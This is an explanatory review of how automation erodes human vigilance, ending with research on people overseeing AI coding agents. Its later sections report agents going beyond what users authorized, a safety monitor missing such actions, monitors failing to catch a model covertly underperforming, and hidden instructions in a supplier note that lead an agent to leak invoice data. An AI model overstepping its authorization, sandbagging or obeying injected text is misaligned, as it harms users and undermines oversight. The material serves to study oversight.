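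About one planted image in six had an odd angle, and screeners were about 6.5 percentage points less likely to miss those. Without this flaw, the airport's overall miss rate would rise only slightly, from 11.7% to about 12.8%. The greater danger is that screeners learn to look for signs of editing, which a real bomb will not have. Flaws of both kinds were much more common when the system added a weapon to loose items in a tray (about 45% of images) than to a bag (7%). Planting fewer weapons in trays would remove many of these flaws, but it would also give screeners less practice at searching trays.

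### Planned outages at Google

Planted failures can also expose people who have stopped preparing for a machine to fail. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google's engineers, gives the example of Chubby, an internal service that other Google programs use to coordinate their work. Its global version failed so rarely that other teams assumed it never would and built services that could not run without it. When Chubby did go down, so did those services, and many of the outages were visible to users.

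The engineers decided that Chubby should meet its availability target but not greatly exceed it. If real failures haven't used up the permitted downtime in a quarter, they shut the service down on purpose. A target of 99.99%, for example, would allow about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter. Any team that has recently come to depend on Chubby then discovers that dependence during a short outage that the engineers control.

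A planned Chubby outage works as a test for failures that everyone will notice. It shows which teams have no backup, whether or not anyone was paying attention. It would not teach anyone to notice if Chubby kept running but returned wrong data. Operators who have to find silent failures need planted faults that are also silent.

### Wrong suggestions in code completion

Programmers who use AI code completion have a task closer to the screener's. The tool suggests the next line as they type, and they press Tab to accept it. For *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a completion tool that occasionally makes a deliberately wrong suggestion, which they call an attention check. For example, a student who needs to increase a counter might see a line that decreases it. Students failed the check if they accepted the line without immediately changing it.

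The researchers tested the tool on 55 students in an introductory programming course. The students had an hour to solve one problem and did not know that some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Those who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab failed far more of the checks (correlation 0.73), while those who looked at suggestions for longer before acting failed somewhat fewer (−0.26). Failing the checks was only weakly related to how well students solved the problem (−0.17).

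The correlation of 0.73 partly reflects how often students accept any suggestion at all. A student who accepts every suggestion will fail every check, and one who ignores every suggestion will pass every check without reading any of them. Comparing how often each student accepts good suggestions with how often they accept planted ones would be more informative. Suppose one student accepts 60% of the good suggestions and 10% of the planted ones, while another accepts 10% of both. Both pass 90% of the checks, but only the first can tell good suggestions from planted ones.

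Hutchison and colleagues used the checks to measure attention and did not test whether they increase it. Students got no feedback on the checks, though the researchers suggest adding it in future. Without it, a student who unknowingly accepts a wrong line has no reason to read the next one more carefully.

### How to read a catch rate

Suppose an employer plants 20 faults and an operator catches 18, or 90%. Twenty faults are too few to estimate precisely the operator's true catch rate, which is the share they would catch over a very long run of similar faults. The usual 95% range for that rate is about 68% to 99%. An operator whose true rate was at the lower limit would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or more, and one at the upper limit would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or fewer.

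| Planted faults caught | Range of true catch rates |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 94% |

Small samples are especially unreliable for comparing people. If 50 operators each had a true catch rate of 90% and met 20 planted faults, about seven would catch 16 or fewer by bad luck. A manager who sent everyone at or below 80% for retraining would be retraining people as good as the rest, and their scores would probably improve afterwards anyway, because such bad luck is unlikely to repeat. Pooling the results gives a much firmer estimate for the whole group, because 50 operators with 20 faults each provide 1,000 observations.

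A catch rate can also give a rough idea of how many real faults remain. Suppose that reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted faults in a program and also find nine real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 90% of the real faults, so there were about ten and one is left. If the catch rate is at its lower limit of 68%, there were about 13 and four are left.

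The assumption that real and planted faults are equally hard to find matters more than the sample size. If reviewers were only half as likely to find a real fault as a planted one, the nine real faults they found would be 45% of the total, and 11 would remain. Planting more faults would narrow the range in the table without revealing this error. People who plant faults tend to choose ones that are easy to invent and describe, while the real faults that survive earlier checks are likely to be stranger. The covert tests at airports are valuable because they allow the planted images to be compared with something closer to the real danger.

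### Faults left behind and lost trust

A planted fault can do harm if it stays in the work. This risk is small in baggage screening, because the planted weapon is only an image on the screen and the system removes it before the second inspection. But a planted error in code becomes part of the program as soon as someone accepts it. Anyone who plants faults in live work therefore needs to record each one and be able to remove it even if the operator misses it.

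Even a good procedure for removing planted faults can leave some behind. Suppose 50 reviewers each meet 200 planted faults a year and miss 20, and the procedure fails to remove one in 100 of the missed faults. The company would then release about ten planted faults a year. Where that would be dangerous, it can plant faults in a copy of the work or in a simulator, though operators may behave differently when they know nothing is at stake.

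Planted faults can also make operators think the machine is less reliable than it is. If it fails once in 1,000 uses and the employer plants 30 faults in the same 1,000, an operator who judges from experience will think it fails about 3% of the time. Operators may then spend too long checking the machine or reject its correct advice. Telling them right after each decision which faults were planted, as the airport system does, lets them leave those faults out when they judge the machine.

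Trust in the employer can suffer as well. Airport screeners know the system tests them, though not when. Hutchison's students did not know they were being tested, because the researchers thought a warning would defeat the purpose, and a university ethics board approved the deception for a single lesson. If a company did this for months, employees would probably find out the first time two of them discussed the errors they had seen. After that, anyone who saw a strange error might assume it was another test and not report it.

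## How can the job be arranged so that attention lasts?

Employers can plant faults to keep operators checking, or they can change the job itself. They can hand the task back to the operator from time to time, automate less of it, hold someone accountable for the result, add a second person, shorten each monitoring shift, or install a device that monitors the operator. Researchers have tested some of these changes only once or twice, and several worked less well than one might expect.

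### Handing the task back for ten minutes

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) used a flight simulation with the same three tasks as the 1993 experiment. An automated routine monitored the engine gauges over three 30-minute sessions. Everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. The remaining participants had the automation throughout.

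During the first 40 minutes with the routine, all the participants caught few of its failures. The two groups that then took over the gauges for ten minutes caught significantly more afterwards. The benefit outlasted the manual period, but only about 40 minutes of the experiment remained, so nobody knows whether it would have lasted a whole shift. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, puts the improvement at about 66%. If that is a relative gain, someone who had been catching a third of the failures would then catch about 55%.

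The experiment does not show why this worked. While they watched the gauges, people dealt with malfunctions themselves, which may have led them to expect more failures. They also practised recognizing abnormal readings and had a break from a dull routine.

O'Hara and Higgins found no other experiment that tested whether a manual period helps people notice automation failures, but Stader, Leavens and colleagues had run one with 60 people, reported in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* (2013). Mouloua, one of the three researchers from 1996, also worked on it. Four of the five groups took over the monitoring task halfway through, and this had no significant effect on how many failures they detected. If the groups were equal in size, only 12 people had no manual period, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The result is still a good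 reason not to count on a gain of 66%.

A manual period can also increase the number of missed malfunctions, because the operator may do the job worse than the machine. The better routine in the 1993 experiment caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions. If 16 malfunctions occur every ten minutes and the operator catches a third of the two that the routine misses, about 1.3 go undetected. People watching the gauges unaided in a similar simulation detected 70%, so during ten manual minutes the operator would miss 4.8, or about 3.5 more than with the routine running. If his catch rate then rose to 55% for the next 40 minutes with the routine back on, he would catch only about 1.8 extra malfunctions, fewer than the 3.5 extra he missed during the manual period.

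With the poorer routine, which missed seven of every 16 malfunctions, the manual period would add almost no misses, and the operator would catch about six more malfunctions afterwards. Handing back the task therefore makes most sense when the machine is mediocre or when mistakes do little harm. For example, a pilot can fly by hand in clear weather or practise in a simulator.

The same idea applies more widely to systems that change how much they do according to the operator's workload or performance. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies of such systems. The systems did better than fixed automation or manual control by about 0.3 standard deviations on measures of safety and of handling failures. With a benefit of that size, the average person using such a system would do better than about 62% of people without one. The estimate is imprecise, and the true benefit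 could be close to zero. Systems that switched in response to poor performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits, perhaps because operators found the switches surprising or felt that the system was correcting them.

### Automating less of the task

A designer can also leave part of the task with the operator permanently. Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much of a task the machine does. In a hospital, a device might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the treatment itself, as an automated infusion pump does. The degree of automation rises as the machine takes over later steps and as it needs less approval from a person.

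A higher degree of automation tends to improve performance while the machine works and worsen it when the machine fails. O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues. It used a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always improves as the degree of automation rises and −1 if it always gets worse. The average was +0.51 for routine performance. Nine of the experiments also measured performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves, and there the average was −0.34. In experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action, the figures were +0.68 and −0.90. Those two figures come from at most six experiments, so their exact size means little, but they suggest that people cope better with a breakdown if they have been making the decisions.

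The evidence is less encouraging on noticing that a machine has gone wrong than on taking over from one that has plainly stopped. O'Hara and Higgins also describe a 2008 experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch with the spacecraft life-support simulation. One version of the automated aid only diagnosed faults, another also recommended repairs, and a third carried out the repairs once the operator approved. People followed wrong advice about half the time, whichever version they had. The most automated version seemed to weaken their manual skills. Automating less may therefore keep operators in practice without making them any more likely to check a diagnosis.

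Researchers also disagree about whether the trade-off applies to trained professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. As the degree of automation rose, the crews' awareness of the situation improved, and they did not become worse at dealing with failures.

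Wickens, Onnasch and other researchers from the 2014 meta-analysis objected in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the automated system guiding crews through the procedures never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the crews still had the working system to help them deal with it. The awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values. With only eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings of how well they could stay involved in the task did fit the trade-off.

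These critics were defending their own theory, but their first objection is strong, because an experiment in which the aid always works cannot show how well people cope when the aid fails. This experiment does show that more automated help does not always make professionals worse at handling faults in the plant. The 2014 meta-analysis included few studies of professionals at realistic tasks, so it cannot settle what happens in a control room either.

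In a simulated air traffic experiment published in 2025, the automation failed once. The 192 participants each had one or both of two kinds of automation. The first highlighted near misses and aircraft on conflicting courses, but left people to resolve the conflicts. The second, a higher degree of automation, resolved conflicts itself. The table compares how often people in each group missed the failure.

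| Automation | What failed | Share who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

The group with the least automation did worst. They still made the decisions, but they seem to have relied on the highlighting to decide where to look, so they missed a conflict that wasn't highlighted. Keeping people involved in a task helps them notice a failure only if their part requires them to look at the evidence that would reveal it.

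Highlighting lowered misses by 8 points when it kept working and raised them by 15 when it failed together with the resolving. Roughly, then, adding highlighting as a second aid reduces misses overall if both fail together in fewer than about a third of cases (8 ÷ 23). Two aids that use the same radar data could easily fail together more often than that.

### Making the operator answer for the result

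In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability with 181 people doing a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. People held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Holding people accountable for speed did not reduce these errors, which is unsurprising because checking takes time.

Accountability did not work as well with professionals. Mosier and colleagues also varied it in their simulator study of 25 airline pilots, and it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this in an analysis after the main one, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Airline pilots already answer for the safety of their passengers, so an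 experimenter's request to justify their performance may not add much.

An employer may hold people accountable for speed without intending to. If a clinic tells radiologists to be thorough but reviews only how many scans they read an hour, the radiologists have a reason to accept the machine's answer and move on. Reviewing results instead of speed would not help much with a very reliable machine. If it fails twice a year, an operator who never checks it will have the same results as a careful colleague in most months. The employer would have to review the operator's checks, or the share of planted faults the operator catches.

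### Adding a second person

Adding a second person may not reduce errors. In other experiments by Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues, two-person crews made about as many omission and commission errors as people working alone.

One likely reason is that people share responsibility as well as work. If an operator working alone catches 70% of failures, at least one of two such operators checking independently would catch 1 − 0.3², or 91%. But if each checks less because the other is there, and catches only 45%, together they catch 1 − 0.55², or about 70%, which is no better than one operator working alone.

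The two people may also tend to miss the same failures, either because both take an alarm's silence as a sign that all is well or because the second hears the first one's opinion before looking. Their combined catch rate would then be below 91%, even if both worked as hard as they would alone.

A second check can still be useful when the two people work independently. In breast screening, two people can read the same mammogram without knowing each other's conclusions. Independence is harder to arrange in a cockpit, where the crew share the same alarms and talk throughout the flight. An employer could at least give the two people different evidence to check. On the Royal Majesty, one officer could have recorded the ship's position from the GPS and another from Loran-C before they compared the two.

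### Shorter watches and more breaks

Limits on the length of a watch are meant to counter the vigilance decrement, which was steepest in the first half hour of Mackworth's clock test. European Union rules allow baggage screeners to review a continuous flow of X-ray images for at most 20 minutes, then require them to do something else for at least ten.

It is less clear whether screeners need a break that soon. In a 2020 study by Buser, Schwaninger and a colleague, professional screeners worked on a simulated baggage task for 60 minutes with no drop in detection. Participants in the autopilot study by Ficarella and colleagues also judged changes as accurately at the end of 90 minutes as at the beginning. Neither study rules out a decline over a longer shift or in a duller job, such as that of a plant operator, who may wait hours for anything to happen while a screener judges a new image every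 few seconds.

Breaks also require more staff and create handovers. If a screener can watch for only 20 minutes in every 30, an airport needs three screeners to keep two machines running. Changing over every 20 minutes does little harm when each bag is a separate case, but it is riskier when the operator has to know what happened earlier. In the grounding, for example, the ship's officers left a GPS failure unresolved around a change of watch.

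Breaks can help only when people miss failures because they are tired or bored, and tiredness and boredom were not the main problem on the Royal Majesty.

### Watching the driver

Many cars can steer and keep their distance from other traffic but still require the driver to supervise. Their makers add a device to monitor the driver, usually a steering-wheel sensor or a camera. The sensor detects hands on the wheel, either by touch or by the small turning force that a resting hand applies. The camera, which often uses infrared light so that it works at night, estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. If the driver seems inattentive, the car displays a reminder, then adds sounds or vibration, and may finally slow down or switch off the assistance.

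A crash on the night of 18 March 2018 showed the need for such a system. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not correctly predict her path. The operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up only about a second before the impact.

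The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by the phone. It also criticized Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and lacking measures against complacency. A camera in the car was recording the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed such recordings. Several months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The experiments with crews give some reason to doubt that a second person would have prevented the crash, but that person would probably have noticed a colleague looking at a phone, which is easier to see than a skipped check of a gauge.

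A live warning could have responded to the operator's glances at the phone long before the crash. But how well such a warning works depends on how closely the behaviour it measures tracks attention. A system that only checks for hands on the wheel will miss a driver who holds it while watching a video. Gaze is a better measure, but people can look at a road without noticing what is there, as the participants who missed the truck on the runway may have done.

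Drivers can also learn exactly how much attention a system requires. Suppose it gives a warning when the driver hasn't looked at the road for five seconds. A driver who repeatedly looks away for four seconds and back for one will never get a warning, despite watching the road only 20% of the time. At 45 miles an hour, the car travels about 80 metres each time the driver looks away.

A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, found evidence of this kind of learning. Over a month of using Tesla's Autopilot, 14 drivers let fewer reminders escalate, so the reminders changed what they did. The institute cautioned that better safeguards were needed to turn this change into more attentive driving. With 14 drivers and one make of car, the study cannot show how common the problem is. Drivers might also find it harder to avoid reminders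 without watching the road if the system tracked their gaze.

Researchers are also unsure how much partial automation distracts drivers. Some studies have found that drivers look away from the road much more when the automation is on, but *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the findings as mixed. Counting the reminders drivers receive is a poor way to settle the question, because the count falls whether drivers become more attentive or just better at avoiding reminders. Researchers need a separate measure, such as how quickly drivers respond to an unexpected hazard.

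### Keeping the skill to take over

An attentive operator still needs the skill to recognize a fault and take over, and Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice that maintains that skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested for a loss of skill at four centres in Poland that introduced a polyp-detecting AI system in late 2021. It measured how often doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

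In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall could be minor or serious. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

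A comparison like this could mislead if doctors had reserved the AI for their most difficult patients or most suspicious cases. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the centres avoided that by choosing at random which colonoscopies to do with AI once they had it. But patients weren't randomly assigned to the periods before and after the AI was introduced, and Sánchez points out that the patients, the season or some longer trend could have changed between them.

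The researchers could adjust for some of those differences. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, so having younger patients in the second period could alone have lowered the detection rate. After the researchers adjusted for factors including age and sex, the odds were still 31% lower once the AI was in use. From a starting detection rate of 28.4%, that would be a fall to about 21.5%, close to the unadjusted result. Age and sex therefore do not explain the fall, but something the researchers did not measure might.

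Even if the AI caused the fall in the detection rate, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the AI to mark adenomas, and searched less thoroughly when it was off. The detection rate alone can't show whether they lost skill or formed this habit. A reminder to search the whole bowel might correct the habit quickly, whereas lost skill would require retraining.

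The doctors were also still practising regularly, doing 648 colonoscopies without AI over the three months, an average of about 11 a month each. If the AI caused the fall, mixing unaided and automated work was not enough to prevent it. There is little other evidence on this. None of the 35 studies that Johnson combined measured whether people kept their skills long term. Two tested people on the manual task soon after they had used a system that varied how much of the task it automated. One found no difference from people who had used fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

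A hospital could watch for the problem by continuing to record how often its doctors find adenomas without AI, but it would have to pool their results. A doctor who does 34 unaided colonoscopies in three months and has a true detection rate of 28% could easily score 15 percentage points higher or lower by chance, which would hide a fall of six points. For a group that does 650, chance would shift the rate by only about three or four points either way.

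## What happens when people oversee AI agents?

Many programmers have recently become supervisors of automation. In surveys by the programming website Stack Overflow, the share of developers using AI agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller (cited in Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

A developer gives a coding agent a goal, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads files, runs commands, edits code and tests the result by itself. The developer can approve each action before it runs, watch the agent work, or review the result. People who approve actions tend to stop reading the requests. Those who could watch usually do something else, and those who review the result often check something easier instead.

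### Watching and reviewing

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the results may partly reflect one company's habits. The developers did some of their overseeing before the agent started. They told it what it must never delete, drafted a plan with it, and split large tasks into small pieces they could test separately.

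They rarely watched the agent at work. Most never chose to look at its reasoning, and a few skimmed it. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too small and quick to need watching. Agents have since taken on longer tasks. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that the longest stretches of work by its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months.

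The developers did review the finished work, but they took shortcuts. Some judged the code by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. They also tended to trust code in a language or library they didn't know. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit".

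Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. A full review is slow because the developer did not write the code and has to reread it after every correction in case the agent changed something else. But a plan does not accurately describe the code if the agent departed from it, and a summary can leave out an important change.

Few people seem to read all the code that AI writes for them. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people about AI-assisted programming, 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running it, while 73% said they ran the code and checked the output. All but one had at some time accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

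### Approval fatigue

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Most requests are harmless, so reading them carefully rarely reveals a problem, and approving them is the quickest way to get the agent working again. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that users accept 93% of requests.

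That figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests get through. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous, and a user refuses 6% of the safe ones because they seem unhelpful. He would accept 93.1% of all requests if he refused every dangerous one, and 94.1% if he accepted every dangerous one, so the company's records would look almost the same either way.

People may keep approving an AI agent's requests more out of tiredness or hurry than growing trust. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

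Even a careful reader may learn little from an agent's request for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an agent asking to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of action by AI agents, including reading secret files, running destructive commands and using the internet. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% (reading secrets) to 36% (using the internet or other connected tools), so most developers did not do this for every kind.

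Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't make up for a careless approval, because an action such as deleting data or exposing a password may leave no trace in the code.

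Knowing the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. A gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some developers may know of a problem because their own carelessness led to one, so the survey does not show that awareness makes people careless.

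### Do experienced users neglect their agents?

Anthropic's usage data show that people approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, which rises to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

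This could be a sensible change in method. Users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing, but once they turn on automatic approval, they can stop it only by interrupting. Approving everything by hand also takes a lot of time. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 15 seconds to read, the user spends 50 minutes a day on them. As *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* points out, manual approval is the default, so some of the increase may come from users changing a setting they never wanted.

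More interruptions don't necessarily mean better protection, though. In Wu's survey, developers mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Developers therefore interrupt mainly to correct the agent's work, and the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many dangerous actions they missed.

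Wu and colleagues' survey found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom read the remaining requests more closely or used more safeguards. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review. The survey relies on volunteers' self-reports, but it is some evidence against the idea that experienced users compensate for giving agents more freedom by moving their attention to where it matters most.

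People who review an agent's code also become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed reviewers who decided whether to accept agents' proposed changes to software. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, the rate rose for 65% and fell for 35%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments over time, which the paper interprets as a sign of habituation more than justified trust. That is plausible, but reviewers would also comment less if the code had improved.

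People can skip checks deliberately or without noticing. When Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their silent-defect experiment, one reported knowingly skipping checks and called it "more of a discipline problem". Another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". A log of approvals would look the same for both. To find out whether automatic approval is reasonable, a company would have to compare how many harmful actions get through with and without it on similar tasks.

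### The strain of checking

Checking an agent's work can be tiring even when the agent saves effort overall. In Wu's survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents said this and also rated at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The activity they most often found demanding was understanding and reviewing code they had not written.

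In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI coding assistants on 60 people doing three programming tasks. They compared working without AI to three ways of using the same AI model. The assistants made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the researchers attributed part of the increase to "verification load", a score based on failed runs, the time until the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switches between activities.

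The score does not measure checking alone, because a difficult task could also cause failed runs and pauses. The experiment was mostly a single session, and the assistants did less by themselves than agents do, so it gives little idea of the strain on someone who uses an agent for much of the week. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic.

### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

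Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. The user has to pursue a goal while also judging whether each step is safe, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. This overload leads people to make quick judgments. They also lose skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned.

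The paper adds that tired users could make the agents worse. Companies commonly train AI models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the company counts that approval as success, training will favour such summaries, and users will have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as possible but don't measure whether it happens.

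They propose six groups of remedies:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent completes a unit of work and presents all the changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | An employer plants known errors, or checks whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same |
| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the task without AI |
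| Workload and scheduling | Users take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Nobody approves work they benefit from, and employers drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny |

The paper tests none of these. Research on baggage screeners supports planting errors as a way to measure performance, but the evidence for frequent breaks is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring users is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people try to score well on it.

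They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but say that a tired user may not examine them and that no display can fix a job's bad incentives. The third is that better-trained AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that current regulations still require oversight.

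"Oversight degrades the overseer" goes further than the evidence. Much of the research it cites is about people using AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than overseeing it. A programmer who reads an agent's code closely and works out why it fails is still practising a skill, so the argument applies best to someone who mostly presses "approve".

### Fewer requests

An obvious remedy for approval fatigue is for the agent to ask only about actions that are hard or impossible to undo. Users seem to want this. In Wu's survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones.

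A company can remove many approval requests by running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what it can damage. Anthropic found that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's requests by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Suppose a user gets 100 requests a day, one of them dangerous. If the sandbox removes 84 harmless ones, the dangerous request becomes one in 16. That should make it easier to catch, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But the 84% figure doesn't measure how carefully people read the remaining requests.

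Permissions can also be narrower. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that let users give standing approval within a limit, such as a particular folder, instead of allowing every use of a tool. Users chose standing approval 3.5 times as often as with an ordinary "Always Allow" button, and each approval covered less. Narrower approvals make a hasty click less dangerous without requiring the user to be more attentive.

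Claude Code's auto mode hands most approvals to another AI model. The agent can read files and edit code within its project without approval, partly because the user can review those edits later. The second model checks riskier actions, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

Anthropic tested the second model on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and the model blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. It could be even higher, because the 52 include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but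 misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

Anthropic considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who had turned off all requests, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every request carefully. Auto mode also leaves users relying on the absence of flags from an automated monitor. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the company's monitors mostly missed an AI model doing worse work without saying so, so a lack of flags is weak evidence that an agent has behaved well.

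To reserve approval requests for irreversible actions, the software has to identify those actions. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built a system that marks each action as reversible, irreversible, or something the agent can make up for with a further action. In a study with 37 people, the system increased their trust and their sense that they could recover from mistakes, compared with a chat interface. The agent's results were the same in both conditions, so the study doesn't show that people caught more errors, and their greater trust could lead them to check the agent's work less.

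### Requests that state consequences

An action can look harmless when the approval request shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse unless he knows what the file contains.

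The researchers tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, with 20 people for each kind. Everyone judged six safe and six unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
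| The same information, organized around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the consequence statement was that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The statement did not cover whether this broke the user's rule.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The statement itself may have helped, but the evidence is uncertain. After adjustment, the share of unsafe actions people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement than with the full log, with a plausible range from about 20 points lower to 4 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either the statement or the full log.

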